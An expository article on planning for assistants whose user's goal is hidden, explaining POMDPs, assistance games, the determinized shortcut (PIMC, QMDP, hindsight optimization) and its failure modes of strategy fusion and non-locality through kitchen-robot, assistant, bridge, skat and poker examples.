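# Search pathologies when planning under hidden human intentions

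## Choosing actions when the user's goal is unknown

Planning under hidden intentions means choosing helpful actions for a person whose goal the helper does not know. The problem comes up for robot arms that help disabled people eat, computer characters that play alongside a human, and language-model assistants that receive a vague request. Much of the relevant theory comes from card games, where the other players' cards are hidden. Bridge programmers adopted a planning method that needs little computation. They consider possible deals one at a time, work out the best play for each as if all the cards lay face up, and average the results. Roboticists use the same method with users' possible goals in place of deals.

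Planning by sampling possibilities has two known faults, and taking more samples fixes neither. Strategy fusion is the error of assuming that the planner can act differently in situations it will be unable to tell apart. Non-locality means that a position's value can depend on choices in parts of the game that can't be reached from that position.

### Goals, beliefs and information sets

Suppose a person takes flour out of a kitchen cupboard to make either pancakes or bread, but has not told their household robot which. The robot could heat the griddle, which helps only with pancakes, heat the oven, which helps only with bread, or wash the mixing bowl, which the person needs either way. It could also ask, but that would interrupt the person.

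The user's *goal* is what the user wants, which only the user knows. The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over the possible goals, written $b(g)$, just as a card player's belief is a probability distribution over the hidden cards. An *information set* is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart, so the player must follow the same strategy in all of them. For example, "flour is out and the user wants pancakes" and "flour is out and the user wants bread" belong to one information set of the robot, so any rule the robot can follow must give the same instruction in both. The shortcut goes wrong because it ignores this requirement.

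Now the user reaches for the milk. Say that a person making pancakes does this next with probability 0.6, and a person making bread with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b'(g) = \frac{P(u \mid x, g)\, b(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid x, g')\, b(g')}$$

Here $u$ is the user's action and $x$ is the visible state of the kitchen. If the robot started at even odds, the probability it assigns to pancakes rises to $0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75$.

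The arithmetic is easy, but the likelihoods $P(u \mid x, g)$ are harder to obtain because they require a model of how people act. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the user roughly minimizes some cost, so the probability of a sequence of user actions falls exponentially with its cost under a given goal. An action that is efficient for pancakes and wasteful for bread then shifts the belief toward pancakes. The update uses only the user's own inputs and excludes the motion that the robot adds. Otherwise, the robot would move toward the goal it believed more likely, count that movement as evidence, and become more confident in that goal.

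Their model user also ignores the robot. Real users may choose actions partly to show what they want, and then the same action has a different likelihood. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) stress that how the robot's belief changes depends on the user's entire policy, the rule by which the user picks actions, and not only on the action the robot saw.

The standard model for such problems is the *POMDP*, or partially observable Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each step, and usually a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. In a POMDP, part of the state is hidden, and the decision maker gets only partial evidence about it from observations. The kitchen can be modeled this way with the pair $(x, g)$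 as the state. The robot sees $x$ but never $g$, and treats the user's actions as observations. Javdani and colleagues model their robot arm this way, with a goal that stays fixed for the whole task.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the usual reference on POMDPs, does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Asking "pancakes or bread?" is an action that incurs a penalty and tends to produce an informative observation. A planner that solves the POMDP exactly will ask precisely when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the penalty.

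### The assistance game

So far the user has been a source of evidence. An *assistance game* makes the user a second player: user and assistant share one payoff, but only the user knows the goal that fixes it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the formal definition. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities, a set of possible goals, a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; g)$, a starting distribution over states and goals, and a discount factor. Chance draws a starting state and a goal, and the user alone sees the goal. At every step both players see the state and act, both receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did. The pair of policies is as good as its expected total reward:

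$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; g)\right]$$

Because the user and the assistant share a payoff, the user has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, even though neither teaching nor learning is part of the definition.

A goal in this sense can be much more complex than a choice between two breakfasts. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding task whose goal is the set of tests the finished program should pass.

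An older model, the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues, also has an assistant that does not know the goal, but it treats the user as part of the environment, with a fixed policy. An assistance game becomes similar if the user's policy is fixed. Finding the assistant's best response is then an ordinary POMDP with one decision maker, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single-agent POMDP still suffices when both the user's policy and the robot's can be chosen. Its decision maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees what the user and the robot both see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the user a complete set of instructions (what to do if the goal is pancakes, what to do if it is bread). It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the robot's belief and, for the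 user, the goal. But this optimum assumes that the two agreed on their policies before the user learned the goal, and people do not normally make such agreements with their robots.

### Why exact planning is expensive

An exact plan has to value beliefs. Leaving the visible state out of the notation, the value of a belief satisfies

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_g b(g)\, R(a; g) + \gamma \sum_u P(u \mid b, a)\, V^*(b_{a,u}) \Big]$$

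where $b_{a,u}$ is the belief after the assistant does $a$ and the user responds with $u$. The maximum stands outside the sum over goals, because one action has to serve for all of them. And each possible response leads to a different belief, which needs a plan of its own. With five actions for the assistant, five responses for the user and ten rounds to go, there are $25^{10}$ possible histories, about 95 trillion. Probabilities vary continuously, so the planner cannot simply tabulate all beliefs either.

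*POMDP solution* reviews the general results, which are discouraging. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving POMDPs with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for any of these. Madani and colleagues showed in 1999 that with unlimited steps the corresponding question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case. The problem remains hard when only the user's goal is hidden. Fern and Tadepalli, whose work Javdani and colleagues discuss, studied an assistant that only suggests actions for the user to accept or reject, and even there choosing optimally is PSPACE-complete.

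Planning is harder still for general teams whose members each hold private information. That problem is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. The coordinator approach avoids this in the assistance game because the goal is the only private information. But at every step the coordinator has to choose among sets of instructions, each assigning a user action to every possible goal. With five user actions and ten goals, there are $5^{10}$ such sets, nearly ten million.

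Practical constraints support the same conclusion as the theory. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) reported that existing methods had failed to find satisfactory policies for problems with more than a dozen states. The building game that Laidlaw and colleagues use has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The robot arm of Javdani and colleagues has few goals, but it moves through continuous space and must respond to a joystick 50 times a second.

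A robot can guess the user's most likely goal and help with that goal alone, an approach Javdani and colleagues call predict-then-act. They object that the robot may not be confident of any goal until the user has nearly reached it, in which case it does little before that. A robot that weighs all the possible goals can help sooner, for example by washing a bowl that needs washing whatever the user has in mind.

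### The shortcut

*Determinized planning* weighs all the goals without planning over beliefs. It solves each possible hidden state as if it were known and averages the values:

1. List the possible goals with their probabilities, or draw a sample of goals from the belief if there are too many to list.
2. For each goal $g$ and each action $a$ now available, compute $Q_g(a)$, the value of doing $a$ and then acting perfectly with full knowledge that the goal is $g$.
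3. Average over the belief:

$$Q(b, a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(a)$$

4. Take the action with the highest average, watch what the user does, update the belief, and start again.

All the computation happens in step 2, and it is easy because once the goal is fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP or a game with no hidden information. Good solvers for both have existed for decades. Solving for a thousand goals takes about a thousand times as much computation as solving for one, which is far slower growth than the explosion in belief space.

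In the kitchen example, suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.75 to the user wanting pancakes and has time for two jobs. Washing the bowl saves the user 3 minutes. Heating the right appliance saves 6 minutes, and heating the wrong one saves nothing. Each entry below assumes that the robot does the job in the left column first and then, knowing the goal, picks the best second job.

| First job | Minutes saved if pancakes | Minutes saved if bread | Average |
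|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the griddle | 9 | 6 | 8.25 |
| Heat the oven | 6 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Wash the bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The robot washes the bowl, which is sensible, but the value of 9 minutes assumes that it will then heat the griddle if the user wants pancakes and the oven if the user wants bread. The robot can do this only if the user's next movement reveals the goal in time. Otherwise, its best continuation is to heat the griddle without knowing the goal, and washing the bowl first is worth $3 + 0.75 \times 6 = 7.5$ minutes.

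### Three names for one calculation

In card games, the method is called perfect-information Monte Carlo (PIMC). The hidden state is the deal, and $Q_g(a)$ is the result of playing card $a$ when all players can see every hand. In the POMDP literature, it is called QMDP. According to the survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, QMDP assumes that all partial observability disappears after a single step, and it computes each action's value in each state from the solution of the underlying MDP. In robotics, it is called hindsight optimization. Javdani and colleagues, who apply it to user goals, treat it and QMDP as the same approximation.

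The formula is the same in all three. The differences lie in what goes into it.

A bridge program cannot enumerate the deals, so it samples them. Textbook QMDP doesn't need to sample, because it solves the MDP once, for all states, and reuses that solution for any belief. It removes only the uncertainty about the state and leaves future chance events random. Hindsight optimization, in the planning research from which Javdani and colleagues took it, samples future chance events and solves each sampled future as though the planner had foreseen it. The two methods hardly differ for a robot arm that moves predictably, because the goal is the only thing left to average over.

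How each method treats other people matters more. In PIMC, the solver lets the opponents see all the cards too. Plain QMDP models no other people. Javdani and colleagues have to model what the user will do next, and in their robots they make the simplest assumption when computing $Q_g$, which is that the user stops giving input and the robot finishes the task alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend QMDP to both players of an assistance game by assuming that, after the present step, the user and robot both know the goal and act as one centralized "hive mind".

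### Why the average is never too low

Let $\pi$ be any policy that the assistant could really follow, one that reacts only to what the assistant can observe, and let $V_g^{\pi}$ be its value when the goal is $g$. For each goal, $V_g^{\pi}$ is at most the value of the best policy for that goal, so averaging over the belief gives

$$\sum_g b(g)\, V_g^{\pi} \;\le\; \sum_g b(g)\, \max_{\pi'} V_g^{\pi'}$$

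The right-hand side does not depend on $\pi$, so the inequality also holds for the best $\pi$:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_g b(g)\, V_g^{\pi} \;\le\; \sum_g b(g)\, \max_{\pi} V_g^{\pi}$$

The shortcut's value for a belief is at least the true value, because the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The same bound holds for $Q(b, a)$ when both maxima are restricted to policies that begin with action $a$. Javdani and colleagues work with costs instead of rewards, so their version swaps a minimum with an expectation and underestimates the cost, which is the same optimism.

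More sampling cannot reduce this gap, because it only brings the estimate closer to the right-hand side, which is the wrong value.

The size of the error depends on how much the planner assumes it knows about the hidden state. Hauskrecht's *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* ranks the common approximations by the values they produce. When all start from the same estimate of future values, one step of exact planning gives the lowest result, followed by the fast informed bound, which assumes the agent learns the state one step late. QMDP gives a higher result, and the highest is the plain MDP value, which lets even the present action depend on the hidden state.

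An overestimate doesn't harm the choice of action if the best action still ranks highest, as it does when every action's value is raised equally. In the kitchen, if the user reveals nothing, heating the griddle first and washing the bowl first both have a true value of 7.5 minutes, so the robot's choice was fine and only its forecast was wrong. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) makes the same observation about card games, where PIMC can overvalue a position and still find the right move.

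The optimism causes harm when it favors some actions over others. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives a small example. An agent can guess its hidden state with action $x$ or action $y$, or it can delay the guess with action $w$. The best achievable value is 0.5. QMDP assumes that the state is revealed after $w$ and the agent then guesses correctly, so it values $w$ at $\gamma$, which is close to 1 in most applications. This makes $w$ look better than either guess. The fast informed bound leads to the same mistake here, although it is tighter than QMDP.

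The proof needs a qualification for card games because it only covers an assistant acting alone, with a user whose behavior is fixed, or with a partner who shares its payoff. PIMC assumes that the opponents also see all the cards, which lowers the estimate. If the real opponents can't see them all, this error counteracts the overestimate from letting the assistant see every card, and the average can be above or below the true value. The bound holds again if the true value is defined against opponents who know every card.

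### From the bridge table to the robot arm

Bridge players averaged over imagined deals before bridge programs did. Experts settle close bidding decisions by imagining hands that fit the auction and considering how each bid would turn out. Players call this a Borel simulation, after the first player to describe it. In 1989, David Levy proposed that a program choose its cards in a similar way, by dealing the unseen cards at random, consistently with the bidding and play, solving each deal with all hands open, and averaging the results. Ginsberg (2001), in *GIB*, credits Levy with the idea and adds that Levy does not appear to have realized its problems.

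Ginsberg's 1998 bridge program GIB made the idea work. For each decision it normally sampled 50 deals and weighted them by Bayes' rule. If a defender holding the king would probably have played it, and did not, then deals that give that defender the king get less weight. This is the same belief update as in the kitchen example, with cards in place of goals. Other competitive bridge programs soon switched to similar methods. Ginsberg acknowledged the drawbacks, the clearest being that the program never makes a play in order to gather information. He built stronger techniques for declarer, the player trying to make the contract, but kept the averaging method for the defenders.

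QMDP came from a different line of work. It was one of several simple methods that Littman and colleagues tried in 1995 while looking for ones that would scale to larger POMDPs.

The best-known criticism is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which calls the method "averaging over clairvoyancy". Long and colleagues quote the book as saying that it can recommend a course that "no sane person would follow". *Game playing*, a set of slides that goes with the book, gives an example. Road A leads to a small heap of gold. Road B leads to a fork, with a mound of jewels one way and a bus that will run you over the other way. Road B is the better choice if you know which side the jewels are on, so averaging over the two cases recommends it even to a traveler who doesn't know. The slides attribute the mistake to the intuition that an action's value is its average value over all the actual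 states. With hidden information, the value depends on what the decision maker will know at the fork.

Roboticists adopted the shortcut knowing the objection to it. Javdani and colleagues state that it never gathers information on purpose and performs poorly where that is necessary. They defend it on the grounds that a person steering a robot arm provides input all the time, so the robot doesn't have to seek information, and that users find a robot's constant queries frustrating anyway. This defense is plausible for joystick control but applies less easily to a user who types one sentence and waits. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe their two-player version as optimistic and rarely tight for typical POMDPs. They also identify a class of games in which it is exact, those where the user's first informative action can reveal the goal completely, provided that the user and robot interpret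 it the same way.

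## Strategy fusion, or planning as if the goal will become known

The kitchen robot assumed it would heat the right appliance, although it had no way to tell which one that was. Frank and Basin analyzed this fault in bridge programs in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996), which became a journal article in 1998. They were responding to a suggestion that a program could handle hidden cards by examining a statistically significant sample of the possible deals. They argued that such programs must play suboptimally because of two separate problems, strategy fusion and non-locality.

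### The definition

A *world* is one complete way the hidden facts could be, such as one deal of the cards or one user goal. According to Frank and Basin, as Long and colleagues restate them, strategy fusion arises because the search treats the player as able to use a different strategy in each world, even where the player cannot tell the worlds apart.

Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, turn this into a formal definition. A history $h$ is everything that has happened so far, including the hidden parts, and $\pi(h)$ gives the probabilities with which a plan chooses each action after $h$. The plan creates strategy fusion at an information set $I$ if

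$$\pi(h) \neq \pi(h') \quad \text{for some } h, h' \in I$$

In other words, the plan combines strategies that suit different worlds into one that nobody could carry out.

The impossible choices can belong to any player, including an opponent. Arjonilla and colleagues describe a modified game of rock-paper-scissors. The first player can leave and take a payoff of −0.6, or stay and secretly commit to rock, paper or scissors. The second player then picks without having seen the commitment. Staying is worth 0 on average if both play well, so the first player should stay. A determinized planner lets the second player answer every commitment with the move that beats it, so it values staying at −1 and leaves. Because the impossible choices are the opponent's, strategy fusion makes the planner too pessimistic instead of too optimistic.

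### A tree with two worlds

Long and colleagues illustrate the error with a small game tree. Chance picks World 1 or World 2, neither player learns which, and the player to move can go left or right. Moving right gives a payoff of 1 in both worlds. Moving left leads to a later choice between options *a* and *b*. Option *a* yields 1 in World 1 and −1 in World 2, while *b* yields −1 in World 1 and 1 in World 2.

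Determinized planning solves each world separately. It finds that left followed by *a* is worth 1 in World 1, and that left followed by *b* is worth 1 in World 2. Left therefore averages 1, the same as right, so the planner may choose either. If it goes left, it must then choose between *a* and *b* without knowing which world it is in. With equally likely worlds, both options are worth 0 on average, so moving left gives up a certain win.

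According to Long and colleagues, strategy fusion causes a wrong move only when two conditions hold. The later options must have opposed values, so that whatever is good in one world is bad in the other. If *a* were worth 1 in both worlds, the player could take it without knowing the world. The tree must also contain a move elsewhere that is guaranteed to be better. If moving right were worth −1, the planner would correctly go left.

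### Going ahead or asking first

Ordinary requests for help can easily meet both conditions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to present last quarter's sales figures and then leaves to catch a flight. The user wants either slides or a spreadsheet, with equal probability. The assistant can go ahead, collecting the figures now and choosing a format later, when the user is out of reach. The right format is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. The assistant could instead ask before the user leaves, which loses 1 point for the interruption, leaving 9. Or it could write a plain document worth 6 points whichever format the user wanted.

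| First step | Value if slides | Value if spreadsheet | Determinized average | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Ask first | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Write a plain document | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Determinized planning goes ahead because its estimated score is 10 points, but it earns 5 on average. Asking would have earned 9, and even the plain document would have earned more than 5.

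The problem appears only when the planner has to choose the format. If it then repeats its calculation, it gets a value of 5 for both slides and a spreadsheet. The method compares present actions across all the worlds at once, but, as Long and colleagues note, it ignores information sets everywhere except at the root of its search. When the assistant was deciding whether to ask, the format choice was below the root.

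More samples change nothing, because the solver returns 10 for going ahead whichever format a sampled user wants.

The belief has no effect on this estimate either. Let $p$ be the probability of the likelier goal. Determinized planning values going ahead at

$$10p + 10(1-p) = 10$$

whatever $p$ is. In reality, the assistant will choose the likelier format and earn $10p$ on average. Going ahead therefore beats asking only when $10p > 9$, that is, when $p$ exceeds 0.9. The determinized planner always goes ahead, so it is right above that threshold and wrong below it. The mistake costs $9 - 10p$ points, which is 1 point at $p = 0.8$ and 4 points at even odds. If the user has already left and asking is impossible, the plain document is the best choice until $p$ reaches 0.6, and the planner misses that too.

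The size of the mistake depends on how likely the assistant is to learn the goal in time. Suppose that with probability $q$ the user sends a message that reveals the format before the assistant has to choose it. Going ahead is then worth

$$10\,[\,q + (1-q)\,p\,]$$

At even odds this equals $5 + 5q$, which exceeds 9 only if $q$ is above 0.8. Determinized planning amounts to setting $q = 1$, which is a poor assumption when the person is on a plane.

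The example also shows that the two conditions are stricter than necessary. The better alternative can have an uncertain outcome, as long as its average value lies between the true average for going ahead and the planner's estimate of it, which here means between 5 and 10. The later options can also differ less sharply. If the wrong format were still worth 7 points, going ahead would yield 8.5 at even odds, and the assistant should still ask.

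### Why the method puts no value on information

Decision theorists call the gap between 10 and 5 the *value of perfect information*. It is the amount by which the expected payoff rises if the decision maker learns the hidden state before choosing. With $R(f; g)$ as the payoff of format $f$ under goal $g$,

$$\sum_g b(g) \max_f R(f; g) \;-\; \max_f \sum_g b(g)\, R(f; g) \;=\; 10 - 5 \;=\; 5$$

So the user's answer is worth 5 points, and asking for it loses 1 point. But determinized planning already values going ahead without asking at the 10 points that require knowing the answer, so it rates asking as 1 point worse.

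Determinized planning would give a pointless question the same score as asking about the format. Suppose the assistant could ask the user about the weather, again with a 1-point penalty. The real value of this question is 4, but determinized planning scores it at 9 because it treats the format as known after any step.

The method can still choose to ask, though. If the assistant had to pick a format immediately, with no figures to collect first, the planner would score slides at 5, a spreadsheet at 5, the plain document at 6 and asking at 9. It would correctly ask, although the question about the weather would also score 9. The method overvalues delay, and asking a question is one way to delay. *Monte Carlo Methods*, an article about the bridge program GIB, describes the same tendency. GIB defers important decisions, which may lead it to gather information inadvertently, but generally far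 less than other approaches would provide.

Researchers ran into this problem in general game playing, where a program must play an unfamiliar game after receiving its rules. The organizers of a competition at the Australasian Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence designed three games to test whether programs could value information. Schofield and Thielscher report in *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing to Incomplete-Information Models* that none of the entrants could, and they attribute the failure to the assumption of perfect information in every sample.

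The test game Exploding Bomb closely resembles the choice between asking and going ahead. Chance decides whether a red or a blue wire arms a bomb. The player can either wait or ask which wire it was, which lowers the reward for a correct cut from 100 points to 90. The player must then cut a wire, and earns nothing if it is the wrong one. Asking is worth 90 points because the player then knows which wire to cut, while waiting is worth 50 on average because the player has to guess. A standard sampling program estimated asking at about 45 and waiting at about 50, so it never asked.

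Schofield and Thielscher (2019), in *General Game Playing with Imperfect Information*, call the mistake "elevating sample to fact" and classify it as strategy fusion. The armed wire is red in one sample and blue in another, and the program cuts the correct wire in each.

That explanation doesn't quite fit their numbers. Their program finishes each sampled game with random moves, so it cuts the right wire only half the time. Its score of 50 for waiting is therefore correct, but its score of 45 for asking is too low, because random moves make no use of the answer. A program that solved each sample perfectly would correctly score asking at 90 but wrongly score waiting at 100. Both programs wait, but only the second creates strategy fusion under the formal definition, since random play is the same in every world. Neither program correctly links its later moves to the information it will have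 when it makes them.

A variant of the game tests whether programs assign value to secrecy. The player who arms the bomb can either tell the opponent which wire to cut or lose 20 points to withhold this. Telling is worth only 20, because an opponent who knows which wire to cut will cut it. The sampling program scored telling at 60 and hiding at 40, so it always told the opponent.

### Errors that look similar

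A planner can make bad choices under uncertainty for many reasons, and most of them have different remedies from strategy fusion.

*Sampling error* comes from examining too few worlds. It would affect the assistant if it had to choose a format and estimated the value of each from sampled goals. At even odds, the standard error of the estimate for slides is $5/\sqrt{n}$ points with $n$ samples, or 0.5 points with 100 samples and 0.05 with 10,000. Strategy fusion in the same example causes an error of 5 points at any sample size.

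Bridge programs have both problems. Ginsberg reports in *GIB* that his program solved 100 of 180 practice problems when it sampled at most 50 deals for each decision. It solved another 16 when he gave it 100 deals, more time and handwritten explanations of the opponents' bids and opening leads. The three changes seemed to help equally, so doubling the sample accounted for only about five of the 16. Some of the program's mistakes came from failing to gather information, and most came from failing to combine several chances of success. Changing the algorithm can help much more than sampling more deals. In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, Frank et al. (1998) solved over 95% of another set of bridge problems with a new search method, compared with 66% with sampling.

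The handwritten explanations addressed a different weakness, a *wrong belief*. An assistant can plan correctly and still fail because its probabilities are wrong. Suppose it assigns 0.95 to slides when only 70% of such users want them. It will go ahead and earn 7 points on average, when asking would have earned 9. A better model of users would fix this, but it would not help the determinized planner, which assigns going ahead a value of 10 whatever the belief.

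The determinized planner in the example goes wrong because it assumes too early that it can see everything. This differs from having *too short a horizon*, where a search stops before the consequences of a move appear. The planner already searches to the end of the task, so looking further ahead in each world can't fix the error. Arjonilla and colleagues treat the number of moves planned before this assumption as a separate depth, $d$. Their algorithm plans the first $d$ moves under the constraint that the player must act the same way throughout an information set, then hands each world to an evaluator that ignores the constraint. Ordinary PIMC is the case $d = 1$. With $d = 2$, the format choice falls within the constrained part, and going ahead gets its true value of 5.

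Increasing $d$ provably never increases the number of information sets at which the plan creates strategy fusion. In a finite game, the number falls to zero once $d$ reaches the end of the game. But the number is a poor measure of how many points the planner loses. In the sales example, a single information set accounts for the whole loss. In other games, a plan may create strategy fusion at hundreds of information sets and lose no points there, because every option is equally good.

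The most similar-sounding error is *lookahead pathology*, in which deeper search leads to worse moves even though the game has no hidden information. Researchers discovered it in the 1980s in artificial board-splitting games (recounted in Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*). Nau and colleagues later found that it was most pronounced in games with many moves per position, little similarity between the values of nearby positions, and a scoring function that gives only a few distinct scores. It is not widespread in real games, though they found it in some parts of chess.

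Nguyen and Ramanujan show that Monte Carlo tree search, which values a position by averaging over the continuations it has explored, can also behave this way. Every position in their artificial games is a win or a loss, and a parameter sets how often a wrong move turns a win into a loss. They prove that if every wrong move turns a win into a loss, and the search explores very widely, more search makes decisions worse even when the program scores each position perfectly. Far enough down the tree, the branches after a good move and after a bad move contain almost the same proportion of winning positions, so the averages no longer distinguish the two moves.

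Both errors are worse when neighboring positions differ sharply in value, which makes them easy to confuse. Long and colleagues found that PIMC does badly in such games, and they suggest this is probably because it always treats the critical decisions as still to come. One can tell the two errors apart by revealing the hidden information. If a program can see all the cards, each information set contains only one world, so strategy fusion is impossible, but lookahead pathology remains.

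A program can also play worse at greater depth simply because of the opponent it faces. Arjonilla and colleagues tested their algorithm on Dark Chess, in which players see an opposing piece only if one of their own pieces can reach it. Against one opponent, the program did worse with $d = 2$ than with $d = 1$. The researchers suggest that strategy fusion at $d = 1$ happened to produce moves that worked well against that opponent.

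## Non-locality, or values that depend on other parts of the game

Planning further ahead under the right constraints removes strategy fusion but not non-locality, the other fault Frank and Basin identified. In chess, a position's value depends only on the moves that can follow it. Minimax, the usual way to solve such games, values the final positions first and works backward. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that this method doesn't require knowing how the players behaved earlier in the game. In *Safe and Nested Endgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm give the example of a chess player who can work out the best reply to the Queen's Gambit without knowing the best reply to the Sicilian Defense, a different opening.

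Hidden information breaks this independence, causing *non-locality*. Long and colleagues, restating Frank and Basin's 1998 article, say non-locality arises mainly because an opponent with private information can steer play toward the regions of the game that favor them.

### The move an informed player did not make

Long and colleagues illustrate the fault with another game tree that has two possible worlds. The informed player sees which world is true, but the responder does not. The informed player moves first and can either end the game or pass the turn. If the informed player passes, the responder goes left or right and the game ends.

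| True world | Informed player ends the game | Responder goes left | Responder goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Informed player wins | Responder wins | Informed player wins |
| World 2 | Responder wins | Informed player wins | Responder wins |

Suppose the worlds are equally likely. A determinized planner playing as the responder finds that left wins in World 1 and right wins in World 2, so it picks at random. But in World 1 the informed player would have ended the game and won, so the responder gets a turn only in World 2 and should always go right.

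If we change one payoff so that the informed player loses by ending the game in World 1, the informed player passes the turn in both worlds, and the responder can do no better than guess. The responder's position still has the same two worlds and the same payoffs for left and right, but its value drops from a certain win to an even chance because of a payoff that can't be reached once it is the responder's turn.

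The inference relies on the informed player being sensible. Long (2011), in *Search, Inference and Opponent Modelling in an Expert-Caliber Skat Player*, considers an informed player who passes the turn even in World 1, just to see the responder go wrong. If World 1 has a probability of 75%, a responder who always goes right wins only 25% of the time against this player, while going left would win 75%. But this player gives up certain wins by passing in World 1, and going right does no worse than it would against perfect play, where the responder also wins 25% of the time.

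Long calls such an inference *sound* because it assumes only that the opponent plays a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. An *unsound* inference assumes that the opponent has a particular habit. It can win more if the opponent does have the habit, but can backfire otherwise.

### Different meanings of the word

Later authors use "non-locality" for several things. Long and colleagues emphasize the informed player's steering, while Long's thesis emphasizes what the other player can infer from that steering, which is the same dependence from the other player's point of view.

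Long thinks that drawing correct inferences from past moves solves only half the problem. A program that does this accounts for what its opponents have already revealed, but not for what its own future moves will reveal to them or what theirs will reveal to it.

In *The αµ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge*, Cazenave and Ventos describe non-locality as choosing moves that are best locally but worse globally. Their example has three equally likely worlds, which the opponent can tell apart and the planner cannot. The planner can make a move that loses in every world, or let the opponent choose between two positions, D and E. At D, one move wins only in World 1 and another wins in Worlds 2 and 3. At E, the planner can win only in World 1.

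The best move at D, considered alone, is the one that wins in two of the three worlds. But if the planner intends to play that move, the opponent will go to D in World 1 and to E in Worlds 2 and 3, and the planner will lose every time. Playing the World 1 move at D wins a third of the games, because the planner then wins in World 1 wherever the opponent goes. A search that chooses the move at D in isolation misses this and assigns letting the opponent choose a value of zero, the same as the move that always loses.

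This is steering again, with its consequences for an earlier decision made explicit. *MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-locality" more loosely, saying that it occurs because determinized search does not account for the opponent's knowledge. That description also fits a different mistake, which Long illustrates with an example from skat, a German card game in which a soloist plays against two defenders.

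The soloist holds the ace of diamonds and the tens of clubs and spades. She must discard one card face down and then win both remaining tricks, with no trumps. One defender holds the aces of clubs and spades. She should discard a ten and lead the ace of diamonds. The defender must then throw away one of his aces without knowing which ten she kept, so she has a 50% chance. A determinized planner simulates a defender who can see her hand and so always keeps the right ace. Every line of play then looks like a loss, so the planner may lead the remaining ten, which always loses.

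Long adds a second ending in which a program can play worse after it learns where every card lies. The program assumes that the defenders also know where the cards are, so it plays to save card points rather than to win.

Long classifies the first ending as strategy fusion. It also fits the formal definition from Arjonilla and colleagues, since the simulated defender acts differently in situations he cannot tell apart. This classification is more useful than the one Li and colleagues' wording suggests, because the false assumption concerns future moves, and a search can correct it by making the simulated defender follow one strategy for both hands. Correcting non-locality requires looking outside the current position.

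### Why part of a poker game cannot be solved alone

Kuhn poker is a tiny version of poker played with a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive a card. The first player can check or raise by one chip. After a raise, the second player folds or calls, and after a call the higher card wins. If the first player checks, the second player can raise.

Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a raise. Folding loses one chip, while calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king. Based on the deal alone, the jack and king are equally likely, so a search that starts here with those odds gives calling an expected value of 0 and always calls. But an opponent who expects this will stop bluffing with the jack and raise only with the king, and then every call loses two chips.

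The second player therefore needs to know how often the first player bluffs. If $p$ is the probability that a raise comes from the jack, calling beats folding when

$$2p - 2(1-p) > -1$$

that is, when $p$ is above one quarter. Whether it is depends on what the first player could get from the jack *without* raising. Checking with the jack loses one chip. A raise with the jack runs into the king half the time and loses two chips. The other half of the time it meets the queen, which calls with probability $c$. The average result of bluffing is

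$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-2c + (1-c)\big] = -\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{3}{2}c$$

This equals the −1 from checking when $c$ is one third, the rate at which a player holding the queen calls in equilibrium. If checking the jack lost only three quarters of a chip, bluffing would match checking at a calling rate of one in six. So the right response to a raise depends on what would have happened after a check, even though the player who raised can no longer check.

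A correct probability for the hidden card is not enough to determine how often the second player should call. At exactly $p = 1/4$, calling and folding have the same value, so given that belief alone, calling a third of the time is no better than calling always or never. The only reason to call a third of the time is the effect on the first player's bluffing.

Brown and Sandholm show the dependence even more plainly with a coin-toss game. The first player sees whether a coin landed heads or tails, then goes left or right. Going left is worth 0.5 to her after heads and −0.5 after tails. If she goes right, the second player guesses how the coin landed, and she loses 1 point if he is correct and wins 1 if he is wrong. He should guess heads a quarter of the time, because going right then earns her the same on average as going left, whichever way the coin landed. If the two values on the left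 were swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the rules and payoffs for guessing would be the same.

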